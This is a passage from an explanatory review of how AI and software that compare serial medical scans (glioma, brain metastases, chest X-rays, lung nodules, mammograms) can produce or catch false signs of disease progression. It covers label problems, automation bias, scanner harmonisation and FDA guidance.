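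The reported accuracy is probably too high. Romano and colleagues developed and tested the four types on the same patients. The five radiologists who read the curves had also judged the outcomes beforehand, and although they could not see those judgements while reading, they may have remembered some cases. The researchers relied mainly on later scans and symptoms rather than tissue samples, with an average follow-up of 12 months. They acknowledge that a slowly growing tumour could have been mistaken for a treatment effect.

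### AI classifiers and their labels

Several AI models attempt the same distinction in glioblastoma. *STRIDE* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes two scans and the number of weeks between them. The model uses the interval to estimate how the image features changed, combines this estimate with the features of the actual follow-up scan, and chooses between stable disease, pseudoprogression and true progression. On 181 scan pairs from 98 patients in a public Russian collection, its average AUC was 0.816. It classified 84.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 61% for always answering "true progression".

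*Timepoint-Specific Benchmarking of Deep Learning Models for Glioblastoma Follow-Up MRI* (Guo and Mirzaei, 2025), an earlier study of the same collection, compared 11 models on single scans. The best AUC was 0.57 three to four weeks after radiotherapy, barely better than guessing, and 0.66 at two to three months. In the STRIDE experiments, paired scans also raised the average AUC across several types of network from 0.54 to 0.71.

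These scores depend on labels that are hard to defend for individual scans. Guo and Mirzaei gave each patient one label for all visits. They used "progression" if the patient had true progression at any time, even if an earlier enlargement had been pseudoprogression. They also gave this label to patients with two or fewer assessments, unless pseudoprogression was noted in the latest report. Taken literally, that rule includes patients whose only two scans were stable.

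In the STRIDE study, all scan pairs from one patient also shared a label. A pair from a stable period could therefore count as "true progression" because of something that happened months later. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish accuracy at a particular visit. Some pairs may also have included the scan that settled the diagnosis, but a doctor needs the answer before that scan is taken.

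Even a label for the right visit can be wrong if it is based on later scans. Patients may change treatment before those scans, and the drug bevacizumab can reduce enhancement while the tumour remains. A longer wait makes slow growth easier to see. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Radiomics and clinical data predict pseudoprogression after radiotherapy in high-grade glioma*, required at least six months of stable or improving scans unless a tissue sample had confirmed pseudoprogression, and only 13 cases had that confirmation.

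Survival times can help check whether pseudoprogression was diagnosed correctly. In the Dutch cohort, median survival was 16.6 months for patients with pseudoprogression and 11.6 months for those with true progression. Part of this gap arises because patients are classed as having pseudoprogression only if they live long enough to have the scan that rules out progression. Median survival was only 11.3 months for patients whose pseudoprogression appeared within four months of treatment, so some of them may have had true progression.

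Tissue is the usual alternative, but pathologists also disagree. In *The consistency of neuropathological diagnoses in patients undergoing surgery for suspected recurrence*, Holdhoff, Ye and colleagues (2018) sent images of tissue from 13 patients to specialists across the United States. Agreement among the 48 who replied was low (kappa 0.228). In one case, 36% diagnosed active tumour, 36% diagnosed treatment effect and 28% could not decide. The test was artificial because the specialists saw only a few pictures per patient and no special stains, but diagnosis is also difficult in practice because samples often contain both tumour and dead tissue. *Development and validation of a deep learning algorithm for discriminating glioma recurrence* counted any sample with glioma cells as recurrence, however much dead tissue it contained.

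Later scans are therefore a usable but unreliable reference, and an AUC of 0.8 measures agreement with a judgement that may be wrong. Possible publication bias and low study quality are further reasons for caution. *Radiomics for differentiating radiation-induced brain injury from recurrence in gliomas* found a pooled AUC of 0.832, but 26 of the 27 papers it reviewed reported positive results, and their average score on one quality scale was 16%.

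### When the growth is real

A doctor who expects pseudoprogression can dismiss real tumour growth. In *Outcome of Initial Progression During Nivolumab Treatment for Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a Korean study of 158 people with liver cancer, 94 had apparent progression at their first assessment, and 22 of them stayed on nivolumab. The next assessment confirmed progression in 21 of the 22 and found pseudoprogression in none. Those patients had spent more time on a failing treatment, which exposed them to its side effects and delayed any alternative.

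Continuing immunotherapy after progression helps some people. Across the studies pooled by Petrelli and colleagues, tumours responded in 16.2% of patients who did so. Most of the studies were retrospective, and doctors tend to continue treatment in patients who are doing well, so the figure doesn't apply to everyone with a growing tumour. Waiting for a second scan is also risky when a cancer grows fast. Sakata and colleagues cite evidence that recurrent glioblastomas grow by an average of 15% in 20 days.

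A classifier could mistake true progression for pseudoprogression more often where pseudoprogression is rare. Suppose it correctly identifies 80% of cases of each. If 40 of 100 enlarging brain tumours are pseudoprogression, it would label 44 as pseudoprogression, and 12 of those would really be progressing. If only 10 of 100 tumours enlarging during immunotherapy are pseudoprogression, it would label 26 as pseudoprogression, and 18 of those would really be progressing.

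## Accuracy and consequences in clinical studies

A false sign of progression harms a patient only if someone acts on it, and most clinical studies of comparison software do not measure whether that happens. Researchers run the software on old scans, compare its output with a specialist's judgement and count the errors.

### Brain metastases that one reader missed

*Automatic longitudinal assessment of brain metastases improves detection of disease progression* (Weiss, Bousabarah and colleagues, 2026) tested a prototype built into a research copy of a hospital's image-viewing system. The prototype aligns up to eight MRI scans of one patient, outlines the metastases, matches them over time and lists the change in each diameter. The test used 158 scans from 40 patients at Yale who had received stereotactic radiotherapy, with a neuroradiologist's outlines as the reference.

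The software found 502 of 607 lesions. Its sensitivity was 91% for lesions of at least 5 mm and 66% for smaller ones. It also marked 82 spots that were not in the reference. On review, 41 were definitely false, and the other 41 needed a second look because they might have been real metastases. The definite errors alone averaged about one per four scans. A false mark on a follow-up scan can look like a new metastasis, but the researchers did not report how many patients the software would have wrongly classed as progressing.

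Two neuroradiologists also measured the lesions on 50 scans from ten of the patients, first by hand and ten days later with the software. The median time per patient fell from 489 to 168 seconds for one reader and from 504 to 317 seconds for the other. Some of this reduction may have come from memory, since both had already seen the scans.

Working by hand, the two readers often disagreed about which lesions were present. Of the 353 lesions, 74 were found by only one reader, and 12 of these later grew by more than 20%. The paper's title is based on these 12 lesions, but the researchers did not test whether the software would have found them. The 74 lesions had a median diameter of 3 mm, and the software missed a third of lesions under 5 mm.

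Also, some of the 12 may not have been progressing. For a 3 mm lesion, growth of 20% is only 0.6 mm, and Weiss and colleagues note that measurements below 10 mm vary considerably between readers. All the patients had received radiotherapy, which can make a lesion swell.

Lesions also get lost in routine reports. Tocilă-Mătășel, Dudea and Iana (2026), in *Temporal Dynamics and Heterogeneity in Brain Metastases*, followed 477 metastases in 73 patients through 422 MRI scans and checked whether each lesion stayed identifiable in the written reports. All lesions stayed identifiable for 65% of patients whose metastases had appeared in a single wave, 47% of those with two waves and 18% of those with three. The criterion was strict, since one lost lesion in one report counted against the patient's whole series. Patients with more waves probably had more lesions that could be lost, so some of the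 decline is unsurprising.

Of the 354 lesions that doctors had monitored over time, 65 grew. If a report describes such growth without mentioning that the lesion was irradiated a few months earlier, a doctor may mistake a treatment effect for progression. Tocilă-Mătășel and colleagues describe this risk but did not count how often it changed treatment.

### Earlier dates for glioma growth

In a 2026 study, Fathallah-Shaykh and colleagues applied change-point detection to tumour volumes from 56 people with low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour. An AI program outlined the tumour on each scan, and doctors corrected the outlines. In patients whose doctors had already diagnosed progression, the corrected volumes showed growth a median of 21 months before the radiologists' reports did. The volumes also showed growth in 13 of 22 patients whom doctors considered stable.

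Without correction, the program gave the same median lead of 21 months but made more mistakes. It missed growth in 4 of 48 patients and wrongly reported it in 4 of 16. With so few stable patients, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 7 to 52%. Three of the four false alarms came from a group of seven people whose brain abnormalities were probably not tumours.

Three-quarters of the patients in this comparison had growing tumours. In a clinic where only 20 of 100 patients had growing tumours, the uncorrected program would detect about 18 of the 20 and raise about 20 false alarms.

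The corrected volumes were also the reference, so they counted as error-free by definition. No tissue sample or later outcome confirmed that the 13 "stable" tumours had really grown. The best independent evidence is that the corrected volumes stayed stable in all seven people with other abnormalities, but with so few people, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 41%. The researchers used the first minimum volume after surgery as the baseline, which could also have created some false growth because a minimum tends to be too low by chance, as it does under RECIST.

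The 21 months may not all be due to AI. The radiologists judged the scans by eye, and their reports contained no measurements and no record of whether they had gone back to the scan taken after surgery. A radiologist who measured every tumour and compared it with that baseline might have closed much of the gap. The paper's listed affiliations include MRIMath, the company whose software it tested. The study did not examine whether earlier treatment would have helped these patients.

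### Chest X-rays sorted into changed and unchanged

Many follow-up X-rays in intensive care show nothing new, so software could save time by setting aside those that haven't changed. Jihye Yun, Yura Ahn and colleagues in Seoul trained a program for this on 550,779 pairs of chest X-rays. It aligns the rib cages, subtracts one image from the other and estimates whether anything has changed. Two thoracic radiologists provided the reference for 533 test pairs from the emergency department and 600 from intensive care, about half of which had changed.

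The program's AUC was 0.80 in both the emergency department and intensive care. AuntMinnie's *AI model shows promise for interpreting follow-up chest x‑rays* gives the results at a "40% triage threshold". At that threshold, the program correctly recognized 237 of 268 changed pairs of x-rays in the emergency department and 261 of 290 in intensive care. These figures appear as "specificity" because the program was looking for unchanged pairs. It missed changes in 31 pairs from the emergency department and 29 from intensive care.

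In *Can AI Improve Triage Efficiency in Radiology Workflows for Follow-Up X-Rays?*, Hall (2023) describes the threshold as the share of unchanged pairs that the program sets aside. Raising it to 60% would save more work, but the program would miss about 54 changes in the emergency department and 60 in intensive care.

The set-aside pile is less safe when change is more common. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pairs are unchanged. At the 40% setting, the program would set aside 360 of them, along with about 12 of the 100 changed pairs, so about 3% of the pairs in the pile would have a missed change. If half of all pairs had changed, as in the test, the figure would be over 20%.

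Some of the missed changes could be urgent. In the emergency department, the program kept all pairs with a changed pleural effusion but only 85.7% of those with a change in pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung. Hall also reports that the program performs poorly on X-rays taken in different positions and does not recognise when staff have removed a tube. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, the radiologist Julianna Czum called the performance good but short of the excellence expected of radiologists.

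A second Seoul program looks for change in particular findings. *Automated evaluation of pulmonary lesion changes on chest radiograph during follow-up* (2026) describes how it outlines pleural effusion and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) on each X-ray and compares the areas:

**relative change = |second area − first area| / larger area**

The researchers chose a separate cutoff for each finding and department. For effusion, the cutoff was 0.29 in the emergency department and 0.55 in intensive care. If an effusion grew from 30 to 50 cm², the relative change would be 0.40, so the program would classify it as changed in the emergency department but unchanged in intensive care. An effusion must more than double in area to count as changed in intensive care.

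The team tested the program on 40 pairs for each finding in each department, half of them changed, and compared it with a radiologist of 27 years' experience. Two other radiologists had agreed on the reference:

| Department and finding | Changes missed | False changes | Program correct | Radiologist correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, consolidation | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 36 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
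| Emergency, effusion | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 33 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Intensive care, consolidation | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 35 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Intensive care, effusion | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 32 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The paper calls the program's accuracy similar to the radiologist's except for effusion in intensive care, the only comparison with a statistically significant difference. But 40 pairs are too few to show that the two are equally accurate. Across all four tests, the program made 24 errors and the radiologist made 4.

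The high cutoff probably explains much of the last row, since it prevented every false change but made the program miss eight real ones. The researchers also blame the way fluid spreads out when patients lie flat. All the X-rays came from the hospital where they had developed the program.

The formula does not account for the direction of change, so the program gives the same result for an effusion that has doubled and one that has halved. A doctor still has to look at the images to learn whether the patient is getting worse.

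### Finding the earlier image faster

Some tools only locate a finding on earlier scans and leave the judgement to the radiologist. Weikert, Litt and colleagues (2023), in *Reduction in Radiologist Interpretation Time of Serial CT and MR Imaging Findings*, tested one called TimeLens, which picks out relevant earlier exams and shows where the finding appears on them. Nine radiologists from three university hospitals measured lung nodules, aneurysms, kidney lesions and meningiomas (tumours of the brain's lining) on scans from 75 patients.

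The average time to measure a finding on all dates fell from 107 seconds without TimeLens to 65 seconds with it, a saving of 40%. When the readers repeated the task without the tool, the time rose by 27.6%, to about 83 seconds. This was still faster than the first round, probably because they knew the cases by then. Compared with this third round, the tool saved about 22%. The true saving for unfamiliar scans is probably between 22% and 40%.

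In 94.4% of cases, the readers could measure the finding on the images the tool had suggested first. In the rest, they had to look elsewhere, but this error is less dangerous than a false verdict because the reader can see it at once. The study was about speed, so it doesn't show whether the readers judged change more accurately with the tool. Four authors worked for Siemens.

### Predicting cancer from a series of scans

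Risk models use earlier scans to estimate the chance of cancer instead of reporting a change. Kiran Vaidhya Venkadesh and colleagues in the Netherlands trained one on 10,508 lung nodules from the US National Lung Screening Trial. It uses a current and a prior CT to estimate the risk that a nodule will prove malignant within three years.

*Prior CT Improves Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation* (2023) reports results on scans from two European screening trials. Including the prior CT raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.91 in the Danish trial and from 0.89 to 0.94 in the Italian one. In the Danish data, the model with the prior CT ranked a benign nodule above a malignant one in about 9% of comparisons, compared with 15% for a model that saw only one scan.

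The researchers matched the benign nodules to the malignant ones by size, so the model couldn't succeed just by labeling large nodules malignant. But the matching also makes the comparison unfair to PanCan, an older risk formula that relies partly on nodule size and scored only 0.64 and 0.63.

A third of the test nodules were malignant, compared with 4% of the training nodules, so false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms in real screening. *Deep Learning Model Performs Better at Classifying Lung Nodules*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, gives an example of how a prior scan can prevent a false alarm. A 78-year-old man had a benign nodule that had not changed, and the single-scan model gave it a high risk score while the two-scan model gave it a low one. Venkadesh cautions that the training data came from heavy smokers, so performance in other people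 is less certain.

In breast screening, the gain in accuracy from earlier images can be small. Imaging Technology News' *AI-Assisted Imaging Tool Could Help Tailor Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) describes a New York University model that reads several years of 3D mammograms. It correctly ranked women by five-year risk 72% of the time, compared with 70% for a model given only the latest 3D mammogram and 68% for one using 2D images. *The LongiMam model for improved breast cancer risk prediction using longitudinal mammograms* (2025) also found a benefit from earlier mammograms, and its model worked best in women whose breast density had changed.

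In 2026, Constance Lehman and colleagues calculated a separate risk score for each mammogram and followed the scores over time. They used Mirai, an open-source model that estimates five-year breast cancer risk from the image alone. According to RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores Over Time*, the study covered 158,807 mammograms from 54,014 women, 817 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within a year of their last mammogram in the study. The median score of these 817 women rose from 2.1% about six years earlier to 6.6% at that last mammogram. In women without cancer, it stayed between 1.8% and 2.2%.

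The steepest rise came in the last two years. *Comparing Women's Risk Scores Longitudinally Could Significantly Change Breast Cancer Screening* (Proffitt, 2026) quotes an editorial in which Ritse Mann and Xin Wang suggest that part of the signal may be early cancer rather than long-term risk. In one of the study's own examples, which supports this, a 75-year-old woman's score rose gradually from 2.0% to 3.6% between 2015 and 2021, then to 15.3% in 2022, when a new mass was visible on the mammogram. A rise caused by early cancer would still be useful if it came before a radiologist could see anything, but it would mean the model was detecting cancer as much as predicting it.

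The medians are also little help in estimating false alarms. If 5% of the women without cancer had a steep rise by chance, that would be about 2,660 women, more than three times the number with cancer. A fixed cutoff could flag far more. US guidelines advise women to consider a breast MRI if their five-year risk is above 1.7%. If doctors applied that cutoff to Mirai's scores, more than half of the women without cancer would exceed it, because their median was above 1.7% at every point. Lehman heads Clairity, a company that sells a different breast cancer risk model.

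### Is the breast changing, or the equipment?

A rising score might reflect a new machine, new settings or new software. HealthDay's *AI-Based Risk Scores From Screening Mammograms Predict Cancer Risk* reports that in Lehman's study, scores rose by 1.13 points a year in women who developed cancer but by only 0.09 in women who did not. The flat scores of the women without cancer are good evidence against a large shift affecting everyone, since such a shift would have raised their scores too.

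This reassurance applies to the groups and not to each woman, because upgrades at six sites could have raised some scores and lowered others without moving the median. Hologic made all the machines, so the study can't show what happens when a woman moves to a clinic with another make. Mirai also combines the images of both breasts into one score, so the score alone can't separate the effect of a tumour, which usually affects one breast, from that of a new machine, which affects both.

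Scan settings can affect an AI program's accuracy without significantly affecting that of radiologists. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined 28,278 mammograms from 22,626 women. For each standard-deviation increase in X-ray exposure, the specificity of a combination of AI models fell by 4.5 percentage points, while that of radiologists showed no significant change. Stronger compression of the breast lowered the radiologists' specificity but not the AI's. The study compared different exams rather than the same breast at two settings. Machines adjust exposure to each breast, so differences between breasts may explain some of the effect.

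Updates to the AI program can shift scores too. The Norwegian comparison by Larsen and colleagues, which ran two versions on the same mammograms, also included 737 cancers that screening had found. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening*, the new version raised 58 of them to the highest risk score and lowered 11 from it. Most of these changes were improvements, since the women did have cancer, but none reflected a change in the breast.

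### How readers respond to a wrong suggestion

Hospitals usually expect a doctor to catch the software's mistakes. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, show that doctors often miss them.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* comes closest to the problem of false progression because it tested false alarms. Nine readers rated MRI scans of brain arteries with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14 of 30, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

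*Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Because the researchers had invented the suggestions, the experiment measured trust in apparent AI advice, not the effect of a real product.

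A commercial product had a similar effect when it missed cancers. In an eye-tracking study from the University of Nottingham, ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms, first alone and six weeks later with AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* reports that when the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the AI missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases, a far higher share than in ordinary screening.

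Readers don't always follow a false mark. On one normal mammogram from the same study, the AI marked three areas as suspicious, but only two of the ten readers marked something for recall, compared with six without AI. The AI had given these areas fairly low scores, which may have reassured the readers.

A wrong AI suggestion can also change what a doctor does without changing how the doctor describes the image. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists in a simulation. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate. An audit that checked only their categories would have missed these errors.

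In all these experiments, the AI assessed a single exam. Readers might find a progression flag easier to reject because they can check the earlier scan, or harder to reject because a change of 1 or 2 mm is too small to confirm by eye and the software's measurement looks more precise than their own impression.

### From a false result to a harmed patient

The studies of brain metastases, glioma, chest X-rays and lung nodules were all retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the software. They report error rates but not how often such errors would harm patients. Weiss and colleagues say a prospective study would be needed to learn how their tool affects clinical decisions.

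In cancer care, the most serious harm that a false sign of progression could cause is probably the loss of a drug that was working. If the woman with bowel cancer is wrongly classed as progressing, her doctors may switch her to a drug that works less well or has worse side effects, and they may be reluctant to return to the first one. In multiple sclerosis, a falsely detected lesion could lead doctors to prescribe a stronger drug with greater risks. The survey of US neurologists mentioned earlier suggests that many would consider such a change, but it did not measure how many patients were harmed.

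RSNA gives a false-positive rate of 24% for the National Lung Screening Trial, which did not use today's AI. A false positive can lead to another CT and, in a few cases, to a biopsy, in which the needle may puncture the lung. Software that compares scans well could reduce the number of false positives, a hope expressed in the editorial on the lung nodule study. The number could also rise if the software mistakes a sharper image for growth.

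*Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of AI for chest X-rays, found that the AI alone reported 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists who used it. The paper warns that a falsely reported nodule could lead to an unnecessary CT, and that a falsely reported pneumothorax could, in the worst case, lead to a chest tube. It also mentions psychological stress.

False progression can also distort the results of a drug trial. Suppose that within six months the disease truly progresses in 40 of 100 patients on standard treatment and 20 of 100 on a new drug. If scan readings wrongly show progression in 10% of the remaining patients in each group, the totals become 46 and 28. The drug then seems to reduce progression by 39% instead of 50%, even though the error rate is the same in both groups.

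Errors distort the comparison more when they are more common in one treatment group than the other. If the new drug causes swelling that makes 25% of its stable patients seem to be progressing, the number recorded as progressing on the drug rises to 40. Compared with 46 on standard treatment, the drug then seems to reduce progression by only 13%. Later scans could reveal the mistake, but patients often stop the trial drug once their disease is recorded as progressing, so those scans may no longer show what the drug would have done.

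## Ways to prevent and catch false progression

Many errors that cause false progression are easier to prevent at the scanner than to correct afterwards. Safeguards applied after the scan still matter because patients move house, hospitals replace machines and some scans are too urgent to delay.

### Before the scan

The *Expert Panel Consensus Guidelines of the German Society of Neuroradiology* treat standardised scanning as a prerequisite for consistent follow-up in multiple sclerosis. Standardisation covers the scanner, its coils and software, the patient's position, the pulse sequences and the resolution.

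Research studies can enforce such rules more strictly than a clinic can. *Prospective study validating a multidimensional treatment decision score predicting the 24-month outcome* describes a multiple sclerosis study in which the first brain scan may come from any 1.5 or 3 tesla scanner, but the scans at 6 and 24 months must come from the same 3 tesla scanner, with the same coils and protocol. Researchers can then measure change from the six-month scan, so a change of scanner before that doesn't affect the comparison.

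A clinic can help prevent false progression by recording the scanner and protocol with each appointment, so that staff can book the patient on the same scanner next time. It shouldn't delay an urgent scan to use the same scanner, because waiting could do more harm than an imperfect comparison.

Vrenken and colleagues recommend 3D MRI with voxels of about 1 mm in every direction. Ordinary 2D slices are often about 3 mm thick, so aligning them adds more interpolation error. In a study they cite, subtracting 3D scans revealed more active lesions than subtracting 2D scans, and readers agreed more about them. To reduce blur from head movement, Vrenken and colleagues suggest making the patient comfortable and keeping the scan short, although a scan that is too short will be noisy.

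With CT, staff can reconstruct the same raw data more than once. If a new machine uses a sharper kernel, they can also make a version that matches the earlier scan's kernel and slice thickness as closely as possible. They have to do this before the scanner deletes the raw data.

### Checks before the comparison

Medical image files have a header that usually records the scanner model and settings such as slice thickness and reconstruction kernel. A program can compare the headers of two scans before it compares the images. But entries may be missing or wrong, manufacturers name their kernels differently, and no entry shows how deeply the patient breathed in. So the program also needs to check the images for movement, noise and missing anatomy, and then check that the scans are aligned.

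The alignment check should use anatomy away from the disease, such as the skull or spine. A similarity score from the area around a lesion falls when the lesion grows, which is a weakness of TopoGate's quality measure. A program that used such a score might reject pairs of scans that show progression.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends checks of this kind. Its *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022) asks manufacturers to explain how their software ensures that images are suitable, and whether the software or the user checks them. If the user does, the instructions should include what to do when an image fails.

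Some mismatches only require more caution. For a lung nodule, a change of kernel might justify using the 25% growth threshold instead of 15%. But if movement has blurred the nodule's edge, the program should not measure it. It should mark the result "not comparable" and send it to a radiologist, because a busy doctor could read a blank field as no change.

Refusals can also make a program look more accurate than it is. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices warns that images rejected for low quality may be difficult cases. It recommends reporting how many cases the quality filter removes, then recalculating the results as if the program had got all of them wrong. Suppose a program compares scans from 1,000 stable patients, refuses 200 pairs and falsely reports progression in 40 of the other 800. Its false-alarm rate is 5% if the refused pairs are excluded and 24% if they all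 count as false alarms. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, but a buyer who saw only the 5% figure would have no results for a fifth of the patients.

A strict filter may also leave little to compare. In the Belgian study of routine brain scans, fewer than half of the pairs were usable.

### Making old and new scans comparable

If the analysis software has changed since the last visit, the hospital should run the old scans through the new version instead of comparing a new result with a stored one. Vrenken and colleagues suggest analysing all of a patient's scans together. Reprocessing may change a number that a doctor has already acted on, so the report should give the old and new values with the software version for each.

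Reprocessing can't remove differences that are already in the images. For those, researchers use harmonisation, which corrects images or measurements so that results from different scanners can be compared.

The most direct method is to scan the same people on both machines and measure the average difference, as the Basel team did. The hospital has to take the first scans before it removes the old machine. Ideally, it keeps both machines running for a while so that each person's two scans can be days apart instead of months. If the differences varied as much from person to person as they did in Basel, scanning 100 volunteers would estimate the average difference to within about 0.12 percentage points, but the correction would still be unreliable for a single patient.

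#### Longitudinal ComBat

Statistical harmonisation estimates the scanner's effect from the patients' own measurements, so nobody needs to be scanned twice. The best-known family of methods is ComBat, which began as a way to correct laboratory differences in genetics. The review *Image harmonization* gives the formula for the version designed for repeated scans, longitudinal ComBat. For one person's measurement of one brain region on one scanner, it is:

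**y = α + xβ + η + γ + δe**

- y is the measured volume.
- α is the average volume at baseline.
- xβ is the expected effect of things such as age, sex and diagnosis.
- η is how far this person usually lies above or below the expected volume.
- γ is the amount the scanner adds or takes away.
- e is random error, and δ is how much the scanner enlarges or reduces it.

After estimating these terms, the program removes the scanner's shift, rescales the error and puts the rest back:

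**harmonised volume = (y − α − xβ − η − γ) / δ + α + xβ + η**

Suppose the model predicts a hippocampal volume of 3.50 ml for a patient, and the scanner adds 0.10 ml and makes random errors 1.25 times as large. If the measured volume is 3.65 ml, subtracting the predicted volume and the scanner's 0.10 ml leaves an error of 0.05 ml. Dividing this by 1.25 gives 0.04 ml, which is added to the predicted volume to give a harmonised volume of 3.54 ml.

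When a scanner has few patients, the estimate of γ for a single region is unreliable. ComBat therefore pulls it towards the scanner's average effect across all regions, which makes the method less sensitive to outliers.

It is hard to tell the scanner's effect from the disease's. If every patient moves to a new machine on the same date, either could cause a sudden drop in measured volume. The model can separate them only by assuming that change before and after the move follows a regular pattern. If patients did start to decline faster that month, the correction could hide part of that decline.

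The standard version assumes that volume changes with age along a straight line, which can also create errors when the true pattern is curved. Desai, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonization of Longitudinal Multi‐Scanner Neuroimaging Data With Nonlinear Biological Associations*, replaced the line with a flexible curve and tested both versions on simulated data from 200 people with five scans each. In one simulation with a curved decline, the standard version left a significant shift between scanners in 89% of measurements, while the flexible version left none. The standard version was slightly better at evening out random error. But when the true pattern was curved, it introduced false differences between simulated scanners that did not differ.

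The same team also combined scans of 504 people from two US studies. Average volumes differed between the studies in 13 of 20 brain regions before correction and in none afterwards. The result held when the researchers estimated the correction on some of the data and applied it to the rest. But one study had recruited healthy volunteers and the other had selected for cognitive impairment, so the correction may have removed some real differences along with the technical ones, even though the model allowed for diagnosis. Desai and colleagues left for future work the study of people who switch scanners during follow-up, who are most at risk of false progression.

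*Validation of cross-sectional and longitudinal ComBat harmonization methods* comes closer to that situation because its participants were scanned on several machines. It reports that three versions of ComBat performed robustly overall, both in limiting false positives and in detecting real effects. However, the uncorrected structural scans, which are used to measure volume, showed no significant scanner effect, so they couldn't show how well ComBat removes a large one. The paper points out that most studies have no participants scanned on several machines and may harmonise "just in case". The simulations by Desai and colleagues suggest that this precaution can sometimes do harm.

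#### Networks that redraw the image

Another approach is to use an image-to-image network, before any measurements are made, to redraw a scan from one machine as if it came from another. Developers can train the network by scanning the same people on both machines and penalising differences between its output and the real second scan. Sinnecker and colleagues report that Dewey and colleagues used a U-Net in this way and made atrophy measurements more consistent across MRI protocols. In 2022, Sinnecker and colleagues considered such networks promising but not fully validated in multiple sclerosis, and probably more sensitive than statistical methods to poor images and unsuitable training data.

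A network that redraws a scan to look as if it came from another scanner can remove or add lesions. If nobody has scans of the same people on both machines, developers can train the network against a second network that assesses whether an image looks typical of the target scanner. If most of the target scanner's training images came from healthy people, a brain without lesions looks more typical, so the first network may do better in training by removing lesions. If most came from patients with many lesions, it may do better by adding some.

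Training on matched pairs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because small lesions hardly affect the average error. A lesion 6 mm across fills about 0.01% of a 1,200 ml brain, so a network could erase it and still have a very low average error.

Developers should therefore test these networks lesion by lesion, on scans where experts have marked every lesion and on scans known to have none. Until a network has passed such a test, it is safer to use its images only for measurements such as whole-brain volume and to look for lesions on the original scans.

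### Checking a suspicious result

When software reports progression, it should show the radiologist the aligned scans beside the measured change, with the outlines used for the measurement drawn on them. This makes it easy to spot a lesion that was matched with the wrong one or an outline that has spread into a blood vessel. It helps less when the change is too small to see, such as a 1% loss of brain volume.

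For small changes, the reader needs to know the measurement error. Under the FDA guidance, software should preferably show uncertainty on the screen, in the same units as the measurement where possible. For the nodule that measured 25% larger, the display could read "25% larger, plausible range 6 to 44%" if both scans came from the same machine. If the scanner had changed, the range should be wider. The guidance also warns that tests under controlled conditions will probably underestimate the uncertainty in ordinary use, so a range based on them may be too narrow.

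Because doctors tend to accept wrong suggestions from AI, it would make sense for the radiologist to judge the scans before seeing the software's result. Reviewing only the cases the software flags as progression would correct some false progression but miss every case wrongly labeled stable, so a hospital should also review a sample of the cases labeled stable.

### Repeating the scan and setting a new baseline

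If the result is still doubtful, the doctor can repeat the scan. Random error changes from scan to scan, so a false alarm caused by it will usually disappear on the repeat. If the threshold for growth equals the smallest detectable change, about 25 of 1,000 stable nodules would seem to have grown on the first follow-up scan, and about 5 would seem to have grown on both that scan and the repeat. The second number would be less than one if the two results were independent, but both scans are compared with the same baseline, so an error in the baseline affects both results. Also comparing the new scans with one taken before the baseline can reveal such an error.

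Repeating the scan doesn't help when the error comes from a new scanner, because the error is the same each time. In this invented example, a patient's brain is stable, but a new machine makes it measure about 40 ml smaller:

| Scan | Machine | Measured volume | Change from scan 1 | Change from scan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | 1,200 ml | Baseline | – |
| 2 | New | 1,160 ml | −3.3% | New baseline |
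| 3 | New | 1,162 ml | −3.2% | +0.2% |
| 4 | New | 1,159 ml | −3.4% | −0.1% |

Every later scan seems to confirm the loss when compared with scan 1, but the patient is stable when compared with scan 2. The confirmation rules in RANO and iRECIST have the same weakness if the scanner changes after the baseline.

A new baseline leaves out any real change between scans 1 and 2. If the old machine is still running, one more scan on it can show that change. Otherwise the doctor has to judge that interval from symptoms and from findings that depend less on the scanner, such as an obvious new lesion.

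Neurologists also set a new baseline after changing a patient's treatment. A drug for multiple sclerosis takes time to work, and lesions that form in the meantime could make it seem that the drug has failed. *Consensus recommendations on regional interdisciplinary standardization of MRI diagnostics for multiple sclerosis*, from the German city of Essen, recommends a brain MRI without contrast agent about six months after the change. *The Austrian MS database and the Austrian MS cohort* gives a target of three to six months after a patient starts or changes treatment for this scan.

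### What regulators ask for

In its final but nonbinding 2022 guidance on quantitative imaging, the FDA advises manufacturers to set targets in advance, test the software under the conditions described in its instructions and compare the results with the targets. For example, a target could be an average error of less than 10% for lesions between 3 and 20 mm. The FDA expects stronger evidence for fully automatic measurements than for those a user can correct. It also wants users to know when the software may make errors that are hard to notice.

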